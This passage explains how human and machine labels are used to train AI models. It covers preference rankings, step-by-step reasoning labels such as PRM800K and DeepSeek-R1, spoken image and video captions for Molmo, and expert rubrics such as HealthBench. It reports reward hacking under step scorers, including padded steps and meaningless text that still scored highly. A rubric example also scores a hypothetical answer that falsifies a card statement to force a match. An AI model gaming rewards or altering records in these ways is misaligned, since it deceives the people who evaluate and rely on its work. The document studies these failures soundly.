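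The two studies probably disagree partly because they evaluated their models differently. Banerjee and colleagues had an AI judge compare the finished models' answers with reference answers, and such a judge may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI that labelled the training data. Driss and colleagues tested their reward models on labels that came from people or from checks against known answers. AI labels are the obvious choice for a small chat model on a tight budget, but human labels still help a reward model that has to predict what people prefer.

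A reward model may not need many human-checked comparisons. In another of Skywork's tests, filtering comparisons with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already checked raised the score 0.9 points more than AI filtering alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used this approach to build a training set of 26 million pairs from a modest amount of human work.

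Human rankings also serve a purpose other than accuracy. Coyne distinguishes raters who apply the designers' judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent a population. An AI judge can do much of the first job and supply some kinds of evidence, but it is hard to see how it could represent a population.

Buyers now want human rankings mostly for subjects where ordinary raters and AI judges are least reliable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, more than half of which cover science, computer code or languages other than English. For these, the vendors recruited people with relevant degrees, experience as software engineers or fluency in the language. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, gave a reason in a sentence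 or two, and could reject both. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset labelled by an AI can be no better than that AI, and that GPT-4 favours answers like its own. They add that no program can easily verify qualities such as a story's pace or plot. Where a program can check the answer, developers often need no rater. In mathematics, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert's example is to ask a model for a poem about a goldfish, once with the rule that every sentence must start with "g" and once without. The poem that follows the rule becomes the preferred answer. Lambert adds that much of the other human work developers now buy goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

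## Step-by-step reasoning labels and why demand for them fell

A ranking shows which answer a person prefers, but not where the other one went wrong. This is a serious gap in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a solution. Checking the final answer isn't enough, because faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right number. In 2023, OpenAI tried paying people to judge every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics. PRM stands for process reward model, or step scorer, a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The labels worked, but within two years developers had largely turned to other methods.

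### How people labelled the steps

A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, with one step per line. Labellers saw the problem, its correct final answer and the solution, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also made progress towards the answer. Everything else was negative, including some true statements. The instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a step, and a step that needed pencil and paper counted as negative. A negative label could therefore mean that a step was wrong or only that it was hard to follow.

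Labelling reasoning steps required specialist knowledge that InstructGPT's labellers had not needed. In the recorded talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) recalls a long search for labellers that ended with PhD students in mathematics and physics. They wanted a job like a teaching assistant's, and OpenAI paid slightly more than teaching assistants earned. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then slipped more test problems into every round and removed people whose work declined too much.

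In the first, more cumbersome version of the task, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point in a solution and could write their own if all were bad. Many of the options were near-duplicates, and solutions included true statements that made no progress. OpenAI collected only about 5% of its labels this way before switching to complete solutions, which labellers judged in order, stopping at the first step they rated negative.

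Labelling obvious mistakes does little to improve a step scorer, so the researchers looked for convincing ones. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions and picked those that ended in a wrong answer but got the highest scores from the current step scorer. The scorer must have misscored at least one step in each. After people labelled these solutions, the researchers retrained the scorer. In this phase, 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were right. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way gave the same accuracy with roughly 40% of the data.

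### Step labels against final answers

To score a whole solution, the step scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 98% each give 0.82. If one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 0.08.

OpenAI compared this with a reward model that had learned only whether solutions reached the right final answer, which a program can check without human labels. For each of 500 MATH problems left out of training, the GPT-4 version wrote 1,860 solutions and each method picked one. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer, served as a baseline. The researchers repeated the test on recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question. Lightman and colleagues report these shares of problems solved:

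| Method of choosing | 500 MATH problems | 234 exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Step scorer | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The comparison between the two reward models isn't controlled, because the one trained on final answers used different solutions, and about ten times as many. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions and used the large step scorer in place of human labellers. Training on steps gave better results with every amount of data. Part of the advantage came from rejecting solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers attributed the rest to the labels showing exactly where a solution fails.

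The step scorer still missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random one back. One solution counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour, and the scorer accepted it. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, and he can return either one.

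OpenAI used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately did not take the natural next step of rewarding a model for high-scoring reasoning steps during RL. Later attempts to do so had problems.

### Machines learn to label steps

Lightman already saw a cost problem in 2023. The cost of human labels rises in proportion to their number, and harder mathematics requires labellers with rarer skills. For example, labelling solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems takes someone who can follow them.

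Seven months after OpenAI's paper, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without human labellers. The method has a model finish a solution several times from a given step, then labels the step by whether those attempts reach the known answer. The resulting dataset was four times the size of PRM800K. On MATH, a step scorer trained on it also worked better for open models than one trained on the human labels. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this partly to the larger dataset and partly to OpenAI's labellers having judged GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those open models write. Step labels, like rankings, are most useful for the model whose answers were labelled.

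Human and machine labels differ slightly in meaning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes whether a step is correct from how much it is expected to contribute to the final answer. A correct but useless step may score low on expected contribution, and an incorrect step may score high if the model usually recovers from it. People are better placed to judge correctness, but a developer who mainly wants correct final answers may not need that judgment.

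*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derived step scores from a model trained without any step labels. Its most efficient version used about 39 times less computing than *Math-Shepherd*'s method.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* credits large-scale RL and reports that performance kept improving with more of it, but the company disclosed little else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers thought o1 had learned from human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* inferred instead that the rewards depended on final outcomes, with other models giving feedback on the reasoning along the way.

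In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed what was possible, if not what OpenAI had done. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, without first showing it any demonstrations. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, a program gave 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for following the required format. Leaving the format aside, training compared each reward, r, with those of the whole group:

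advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training applies that score to every token in the answer, so nobody has to label the steps.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its pre-training, which included a lot of worked mathematics and code, helped somewhat.

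DeepSeek also tested its models on the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used. R1-Zero solved 95.9% with one attempt each, whereas OpenAI's step scorer had reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. Much of the difference probably comes from generally better models, because DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, already solved 90.2%. Even so, these scores left little room for step labels to improve results on the test that had been used to show their value.

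### Why DeepSeek did without step scorers

DeepSeek tried step scorers and gave three reasons for not relying on them, including that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI had avoided this problem by training its model to write one step per line. Reasoning models are also harder to score by step because they often make a mistake, then go back and correct it, so a solution can still be right after its first error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) builds a step scorer for this kind of reasoning and finds that a scorer trained on PRM800K tends to accept wrong steps.

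DeepSeek's second reason is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Machine labels may not be good enough, and human labelling is difficult to scale.

The third problem is reward hacking, which DeepSeek considers inevitable once a learned model scores the steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) documents several cases. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model wrote more steps thinking about the problem and fewer working towards a solution. With a different reward calculation, it learned to put everything into one enormous step. It also produced meaningless text that received high scores. Adding a check of the final answer helped.

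DeepSeek acknowledged that step scorers are good at choosing among finished answers, but found their benefit during large-scale RL too small to justify the extra computing. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) later found that even for choosing answers, separate step scorers gave reasoning models such as R1 little or no benefit and could do worse than a majority vote.

### What developers wanted from experts instead

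DeepSeek still needed people for other work. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the public model, R1, annotators rewrote samples of it in a more natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote more samples the same way, and people checked the results. An early version trained on this data scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. After more training, including further RL, the final model reached 79.8%.

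The RL stage used about 80,000 reasoning problems, many from exams, competitions and programming sites. People wrote these too, but earlier and for other purposes. DeepSeek concluded that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

Manu Sharma of Labelbox, a data vendor, described a similar change on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in mid-2025. Sharma said that academics had struggled to write out their reasoning for models to imitate, and that developers had largely switched to asking for a problem, a solution and a way to grade attempts, expecting RL to produce the reasoning. In fields without an answer key, the way to grade attempts is often a rubric.

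This account is plausible, although it suits the interests of Labelbox, which sponsored the episode and sells the newer kind of data. When advising companies, the host, Nathan Labenz, had also struggled to get people to write out their reasoning. A bookkeeper who spots the duplicate hotel bill at a glance, for example, may have no steps to report. DeepSeek, which had no such product to sell, observed that human-written answers often leave out the reflection and checking a model needs to learn.

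Demand for step labels fell mainly because machines could produce them and RL on final answers didn't need them. The difficulty of writing out reasoning doesn't explain the fall, because PRM800K's labellers only judged reasoning that a model had written. No public figures show how far demand fell for step labels or written-out reasoning, but Dzieza's interviews show that some workers still write out reasoning.

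Mathematical proofs may be an exception. Lightman suggested step labels for proofs in 2023 because a proof has no final answer to check, and DeepSeek left proofs out of its RL data because their correctness is hard to determine.

### Step scoring in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still interested in step scorers, but they now train many of them without human labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them central to improving answers with extra computing and to identifying which parts of an attempt deserve credit. In its method, a model examines a solution's steps and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, yet the model also gets better at judging steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains step scorers without known answers by using more computing for verification. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable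 Rewards* (2026), other researchers replace human annotators with formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically.

These scorers also make mistakes. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a scorer that writes out its checks before judging each step. After marking one step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, R1 judged 64 of its own solutions to a Chinese olympiad problem and accepted 39, of which only 10 were correct. *VeriGate* (2026) still warns against naively using a step scorer as the main reward.

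People therefore still help to test the scorers. *PRMBench* (2025) contains 83,456 step labels for this purpose, produced with language models and human filtering. Human evidence needs checking too. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), which examines ways of combining step scores, withdrew a claim based on three independent experts because their completed workbooks were byte-for-byte identical.

Sharma also thought developers might still want people to audit reasoning traces. Annotation tools now support this work. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes one mode in which annotators mark the first error, as PRM800K's labellers did, and another in which they rate every step. The tool can also show rating buttons beside each step an AI agent has taken, and in some projects people also edit such steps. An agent's steps are actions, such as opening a file, and *Program Learning with Verifiable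 Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until the outcome of the whole attempt is known.

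## Images, speech and video: the Molmo datasets and multimodal chat tools

The labellers behind InstructGPT, Llama 2 and PRM800K worked only with text. A model that answers questions about photographs, charts or recordings needs multimodal data, which links text to images, sound or video. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, released Molmo, a family of models that accept images as well as text. It also released PixMo, a new collection of training data, and described how it had made the models and the data.

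Many open models at the time were trained on image descriptions written by proprietary models such as GPT-4V. This is cheap, but the developer is partly copying an existing model and learns little about how to build one from scratch. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) set out to train a competitive model without such descriptions, so they needed people to describe the images.

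### Describing images aloud

People who type image descriptions tend to mention a few obvious things and stop. Long paragraphs take time to type, and some annotators may paste in a chatbot's answer. The researchers therefore asked annotators to talk about each image for at least 60 seconds, and later 90. Annotators had seven questions to guide them, about their first impression, the objects and their number, any text, positions, subtle details, the background, and the style and colours.

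Speaking let annotators give far more detail in less time. The recordings were also evidence that a person had done the work. Someone could still read a chatbot's answer aloud, but that would save less effort than pasting it.

Software transcribed the speech, and a language model that couldn't see the image tidied the transcript. At first three people described each image, and the model merged their accounts. Later the researchers used one person per image and saw no loss of quality. The resulting dataset has 712,000 images with captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older, widely used dataset.

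These annotators were not experts. Deitke and colleagues describe them as untrained and relied on the task's design to get good work from them.

### Pointing and asking

For a second dataset, annotators chose something in an image, described it and clicked on every instance of it. Clicking is much faster than drawing a box or tracing an outline. The dataset has 2.3 million pointing questions on 223,000 images. Some of the questions are about things that aren't in the image, so that the model learns to respond that they are absent.

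Pointing also helps a model count. Molmo numbers its points as it writes them, so the last number is the total. On one set of difficult counting questions, a version that pointed first was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a version that gave only the total. A version trained on random locations was right only 76.3% of the time, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

In the third dataset, annotators wrote questions about images. A text-only language model answered them using a machine-written caption and any text that software had read from the image. If the answer was wrong, the annotator explained the problem and the model tried again until the annotator accepted its answer. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs to use as demonstrations.

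Some skills needed no annotators. To teach Molmo to tell the time, a program drew 826,000 clock faces. Because the program set the hands, the correct time for each image was already known. On photographs and film stills of real clocks, a 7-billion-parameter Molmo model read the time correctly in 68.2% of cases, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4o.

### What the human data added

To measure what each dataset contributed, Deitke and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the data removed or replaced. They tested each version on 11 benchmarks and had people compare its answers with those of the standard model.

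| Training data | Average on 11 benchmarks | Wins against the standard model, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 76.9% | – |
| Without the spoken captions | 74.9% | 35% |
| Without the annotators' questions and answers | 76.8% | 40% |
| Existing academic datasets only for fine-tuning | 72.5% | 17% |
| GPT-4o captions in place of the spoken ones | 77.5% | 55% |

Removing the annotators' questions and answers barely changed the benchmark average, but people clearly liked the resulting model less. A developer who looked only at benchmarks might have decided this data wasn't worth buying.

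In the last row, GPT-4o described the same images and the resulting model did slightly better on both measures, which weakens the case for human captions. The spoken captions showed that a developer could train a model without relying on another company's, but not that people described images better than the best model of 2024. The choice of images seems to have mattered too. Training on an existing set of 158,000 images with GPT-4 captions gave an average of 74.9%, while training on 178,000 of PixMo's images with spoken captions gave 76.3%.

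### From images to video

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended these methods to video, using crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific. Software cut each video into clips of 10 to 30 seconds, with shorter clips where more was happening. Workers watched each clip without sound, described it aloud and corrected the transcript of their description. They then described the whole video.

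The finished captions cover 104,000 videos and average 924 words. A language model produced them by merging the workers' accounts with the original Molmo model's descriptions of individual frames.

A model trained on the human transcripts alone mentioned 13.3% of the facts in a set of human test captions. When the transcripts were merged with machine-written frame descriptions, the model mentioned 25.4%. The share of its statements that matched the test captions fell from 66.7% to 59.5%, although some of the unmatched statements may have been true details that no person had mentioned. The frame descriptions may have added so much because the researchers had asked workers to concentrate on what changed during a clip.

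For pointing, a language model wrote queries from machine-written captions. Workers answered them by taking a screenshot at the right moment in the video and clicking on each object. This produced more than 650,000 queries on 280,000 videos.

A model trained only on older academic pointing data counted correctly in 9.0% of the new dataset's validation questions, compared with 34.3% for a model trained only on the new data. But on a counting test drawn from one of the academic sources, the model trained on the older data did slightly better, at 61.6% against 60.0%. The new annotations therefore helped mainly with the wider range of questions they were designed to cover.

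Pointing in video was still hard for every model. On a score out of 100 that penalises missed objects and incorrect points, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 got 38.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 20.0. Human pointing data was more clearly useful here than human captions had been for still images, because the leading proprietary models could not yet point well enough in video to replace it.

### What the annotation tool has to handle

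Spoken descriptions need a microphone, live transcription and a way to correct the transcript. Video needs playback controls, and the tool has to keep the picture, the transcript and the annotator's marks in sync, because a mark that is half a second late may end up on the wrong object.

Molmo 2's tool saves the time and the horizontal and vertical position of every click. Workers can also mark a question as unanswerable or say that they are unsure. The model's output uses a format similar to that of the saved clicks. The line "12.5 1 640 215" means that, 12.5 seconds into the video, object 1 is at horizontal position 640 and vertical position 215, each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The object keeps its number from frame to frame, so the model can follow it.

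Clark and colleagues' point data may be less useful for videos much longer than three minutes. They stored points for frames half a second apart, but their model has to sample frames from these longer videos less often, so the frames it receives may not match the stored points. Time stamps also help in training. When the researchers removed them from the model's input, its captioning score fell from 39.5 to 37.4.

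Commercial tools also have to combine several kinds of file in one conversation. The data vendor Labelbox sells a multimodal chat editor for this. *Improve multimodal evaluations with enhanced arena style experience* (Labelbox, 2024) describes live conversations with up to 10 models at once, which can include text, images, video, audio and documents. People can rate, rank, rewrite or classify the models' answers. Labelbox's documentation also describes a mode for judging imported conversations, labels for single messages or whole conversations, and an experimental feature for labelling reasoning steps.

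The editor also controls the order of work. According to Labelbox's *Reinventing AI evaluation* (2025), a worker typically annotates the prompt, judges each answer, and then ranks the answers or picks the best one before continuing the conversation. The worker can't submit the form until every required field is complete, and a strip beside the scrollbar marks anything missing.

Labelbox says its redesigns make the work faster and the data better, but it gives no measurements to support this. Its descriptions are better evidence of what the editor can do than of how well people work with it. For example, a worker who ranks 10 answers about an hour-long recording may have to check each answer against the recording.

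### One question, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, has fallen since the previous quarter. A user gives a model the filings for both quarters, a chart of freight costs and an hour-long recording of the earnings call. The user asks whether freight costs caused most of the fall, as the finance chief said on the call. The model's answer is yes, and a financial analyst has to check it.

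The filings show that revenue rose from $500 million to $520 million while cost of sales rose from $300 million to $322.4 million, so gross margin fell from 40% to 38%. The chart shows freight rising from 5% to 6% of revenue, which accounts for half of that fall.

This reasoning works only if the company counts freight as a cost of sales. Some companies record the cost of shipping to customers as a selling expense, which doesn't affect gross margin. An analyst would know to look for the accounting note, which an untrained annotator might never think to do.

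For someone else to check the corrected answer, the tool has to save a link from each claim to its evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What the tool saves |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin fell from 40% to 38% | Two filings | File versions, page numbers, the four figures and the calculation |
| Freight is part of cost of sales | Accounting note | Page number and the exact passage |
| Freight rose from 5% to 6% of revenue | Chart | The region around the two bars, the values, and whether the analyst read them from labels or estimated them |
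| The finance chief blamed freight for most of the fall | Recording | Start and end times, speaker, corrected transcript and original audio |

With the time stamps, a reviewer can check the finance chief's words in ten seconds instead of listening for an hour. The original audio matters because transcription software can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". If the evidence is saved for each claim separately, the reviewer doesn't have to recheck the filings because of a misread bar on the chart.

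The tool should keep the model's first answer too, so that the two versions can form a preference pair.

### How well models now describe what they see

There is no longer much reason to pay people to write descriptions of ordinary photographs from scratch. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 judgments for *CapArena*, comparing detailed descriptions by 14 models and by people. GPT-4o did as well as the human writers or better, partly because people sometimes overlooked details. Most open models did worse than the human writers. The models' common failures involved unusual scenes, small but important details, scenes that required background knowledge, and clocks.

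Judging long descriptions took an average of 142 seconds per comparison, or about 257 hours in total. The judges had first tried scoring each description from 1 to 5, but their scores were too inconsistent. Annotators for *Cockatiel* (2025) also found a single overall score confusing, so the researchers asked them five specific questions about each video caption instead.

Developers had good reasons to switch to machine-written captions. *PerceptionLM* (2025) calls synthetic annotation the predominant approach and describes using open models to produce about 66 million image and video samples. For *GPIC* (2026), a model captioned 100 million images, and people produced reference captions by correcting model-written drafts. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a person checked captions of at most twelve words, and only 16 of the 1,063 verified captions, including those for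 duplicate images, had needed changes. This rate may not hold for captions of several hundred words.

Machine labels can also be better training data than human ones. *Score2Instruct* (2025) reports that machine-annotated instructions about video quality trained a better model than a human-annotated set. In *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025), synthetic captions alone worked better than the same number of real ones, and a mixture worked better than either. In *GTASA* (2026), by contrast, people's video captions won 62% to 63% of comparisons with a model's, but that model had only 2 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

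Professional video is harder for both people and models to describe. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, found that untrained annotators confuse a camera moving forward with a lens zooming in. Models mix up left and right, describe actions that don't happen, or label a moving camera as still. Both annotators and models may mistake a hand on the right of the picture for the person's right hand.

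The researchers spent a year working with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other video professionals to agree on what a description should cover and what each term means. Trained annotators then labelled details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake, and a model drafted a caption of 200 to 400 words. The annotators wrote a critique explaining what was wrong and how to fix it, the model revised the caption, and the annotators adjusted the critique until the revised caption was accurate. In the researchers' own user study, this method was faster and more accurate than having people edit captions by hand, as Meta's annotators had edited answers for Llama 3.

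Each example contains a draft caption, a critique and an improved caption, so it can be used as a demonstration, a preference pair or training in how to write critiques. Cen and colleagues used examples from about 4,000 videos to train an open model that outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro at this kind of description. The gains depended on the critiques being accurate, complete and specific about how to fix the caption.

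## Scoring criteria written by professionals: HealthBench and later studies

A rubric applies to every answer to the same request, unlike the critiques that video professionals wrote for captions, which each applied to one answer. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a large public set of rubrics for testing how well models handle questions about health.

### What the physicians wrote

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a user and a model, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. To score these replies, 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria. *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that the work took a year and that the physicians together covered 49 languages and 26 medical fields.

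Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Physicians wrote most criteria for one specific conversation each, but 34 criteria apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics from 3,474 conversations to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. The median rubric in that set had 12 criteria, and the longest had 48. About 30% of the criteria described something an answer should avoid.

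HealthBench's conversations are less realistic than its criteria. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that most are synthetic and 85% are in English, and points out that real patients change the subject and raise unexpected worries. OpenAI has since applied the same method to real clinicians' chats in a professional edition (*K-Bench*, 2026).

Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the reply. Each request gives it the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and it checks whether the reply meets that criterion. A rubric with 12 criteria takes 12 requests. The final score is the total points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the highest total possible.

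### Scoring one answer

The bookkeeper's rubric for the expense sheets works the same way. In that task, the errors are in the claims and the card statement is correct. Suppose a model answers, "The claims list the $180 hotel bill twice. The other $18 comes from a taxi fare, so I changed the card statement from $46 to $64."

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds that the claims list the hotel bill twice | +5 | Yes | 5 |
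| Finds that the claims give the $46 taxi fare as $64 | +5 | No | 0 |
| Shows that the differences add up to $198 | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Alters the card statement to force a match | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer earns 3 of 12 possible points, or 25%. Without the negative criterion it would score 58%, which is high for an answer that falsified a record.

The second verdict depends on the criterion's wording. If the bookkeeper had written only "identifies the taxi fare", a grader could reasonably have awarded the five points, and the score would have been 67%.

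### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader against 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that it achieved a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a grader finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Accuracy would be misleading here because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

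GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%. The check covered only the 34 shared criteria, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations. Those may be easier to grade because they are more specific, or harder because they need more medical knowledge.

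A later study, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, found much closer agreement, with GPT-4.1 as the grader matching physicians on 189 of 197 items. The standard for comparison was cleaner in this study because a third physician had settled the cases on which the first two disagreed, and the researchers had dropped five items with conflicting rubrics.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' disagreement about whether a reply meets a written criterion has little to do with some being stricter than others, since the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations should therefore help a little, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about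 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and none of the features they tested could predict it well.

### From a test score to a reward

A rubric that can score a finished model can also score a model's attempts during RL. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI. Their basic formula is:

r = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

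The verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the simplest case, a rubric with a single criterion. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid.

They worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earns points by avoiding the mistake. If the bookkeeper did this, the fourth criterion would become "leaves the card statement alone", worth 4 points, and the example answer would earn 7 out of 16, or 44%. An answer that said only "I don't know" would earn 25% for leaving the statement alone, compared with 0% under the original rubric.

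This apparent flaw does not affect the kind of RL that Gunjal and colleagues used. As with DeepSeek-R1, training subtracts the group average from each score and divides the difference by the group's spread. The result stays the same when rewording the pitfall raises every score by a constant and shrinks the gaps between scores by the same factor.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This method needs one request per answer instead of one per criterion and worked slightly better overall. They used it to compare several kinds of training data on HealthBench, training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 conversations and testing it on 1,000 others.

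| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, machine-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, machine-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Using rubrics was far more useful than having the model imitate expert answers, but the physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model had written from a reference answer. This result is more credible because Scale AI sells expert data and has little to gain from reporting it. Experts still contributed to the machine-written rubrics, which drew on their knowledge through the reference answers. But the result suggests that an expert who has already written or approved a good answer may not need to write the rubric as well.

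In the main experiments, training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on plain ratings. This advantage is probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored the finished models, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers it scores highly. The improvement was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that can be scored without a judge.

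Weighting the criteria by importance also seemed to matter little. In a test with machine-written rubrics, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls, the negative criteria that describe likely mistakes, left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the machine-written pitfalls were poor, because anticipating a model's mistakes takes human intuition and experience. If so, negative criteria are among the more useful things an expert can write.

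Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone.

### ComplexConstraints

The most direct evidence that expert rubrics can train a model comes from *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper written entirely by employees of Surge AI, which sells such rubrics. The company's experts wrote 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, plus a public test of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria. Most of the training prompts ask for office work, such as drafting a business document or scheduling people whose availability conflicts.

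A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so a model with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would pass 36% of the time. In June 2026 the best model on the public test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the tasks. For training, the reward was instead the share of criteria met, so an answer that met 28 out of 30 received a higher reward than one that met 15.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

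| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New ComplexConstraints prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, share of tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, share of tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the first test, the trained model nearly matched a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not received this training and met 73.9% of the criteria. The other two tests are better evidence because other organisations wrote them and they have their own grading methods. Some of the largest gains were on long conversations, although every training prompt was a single message. On MultiChallenge questions about remembering earlier instructions, the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time.

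These numbers come from a single training run, so nobody knows how much they would vary in a repeat. The study also didn't test the same prompts with machine-written rubrics, which is the comparison a buyer would most want. Mehta and colleagues point to an earlier project that used machine-written rubrics and gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, compared with 8.4 in their own study, but they acknowledge that it started from a different model and trained it differently. The experiment shows that a small set of expert rubrics works, but not that experts had to write them. The paper also reports gains from using rubrics as graders in a simulated workplace.

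### Rubrics against preferences

Rubrics replaced preference rankings in some of this work with little direct testing of which better captures an expert's judgment. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at Stanford University, compared the two in law. Harvey, a legal AI company, provided 30 tasks and the rubrics its experts had written for them, and 51 practising lawyers did the judging. Eleven worked for two large law firms and took part pro bono, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their median experience was ten years.

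For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three documents, following instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate. A lawyer scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating methods between tasks. The researchers then checked how closely each method's ranking matched the intended order.

| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
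| Better document preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

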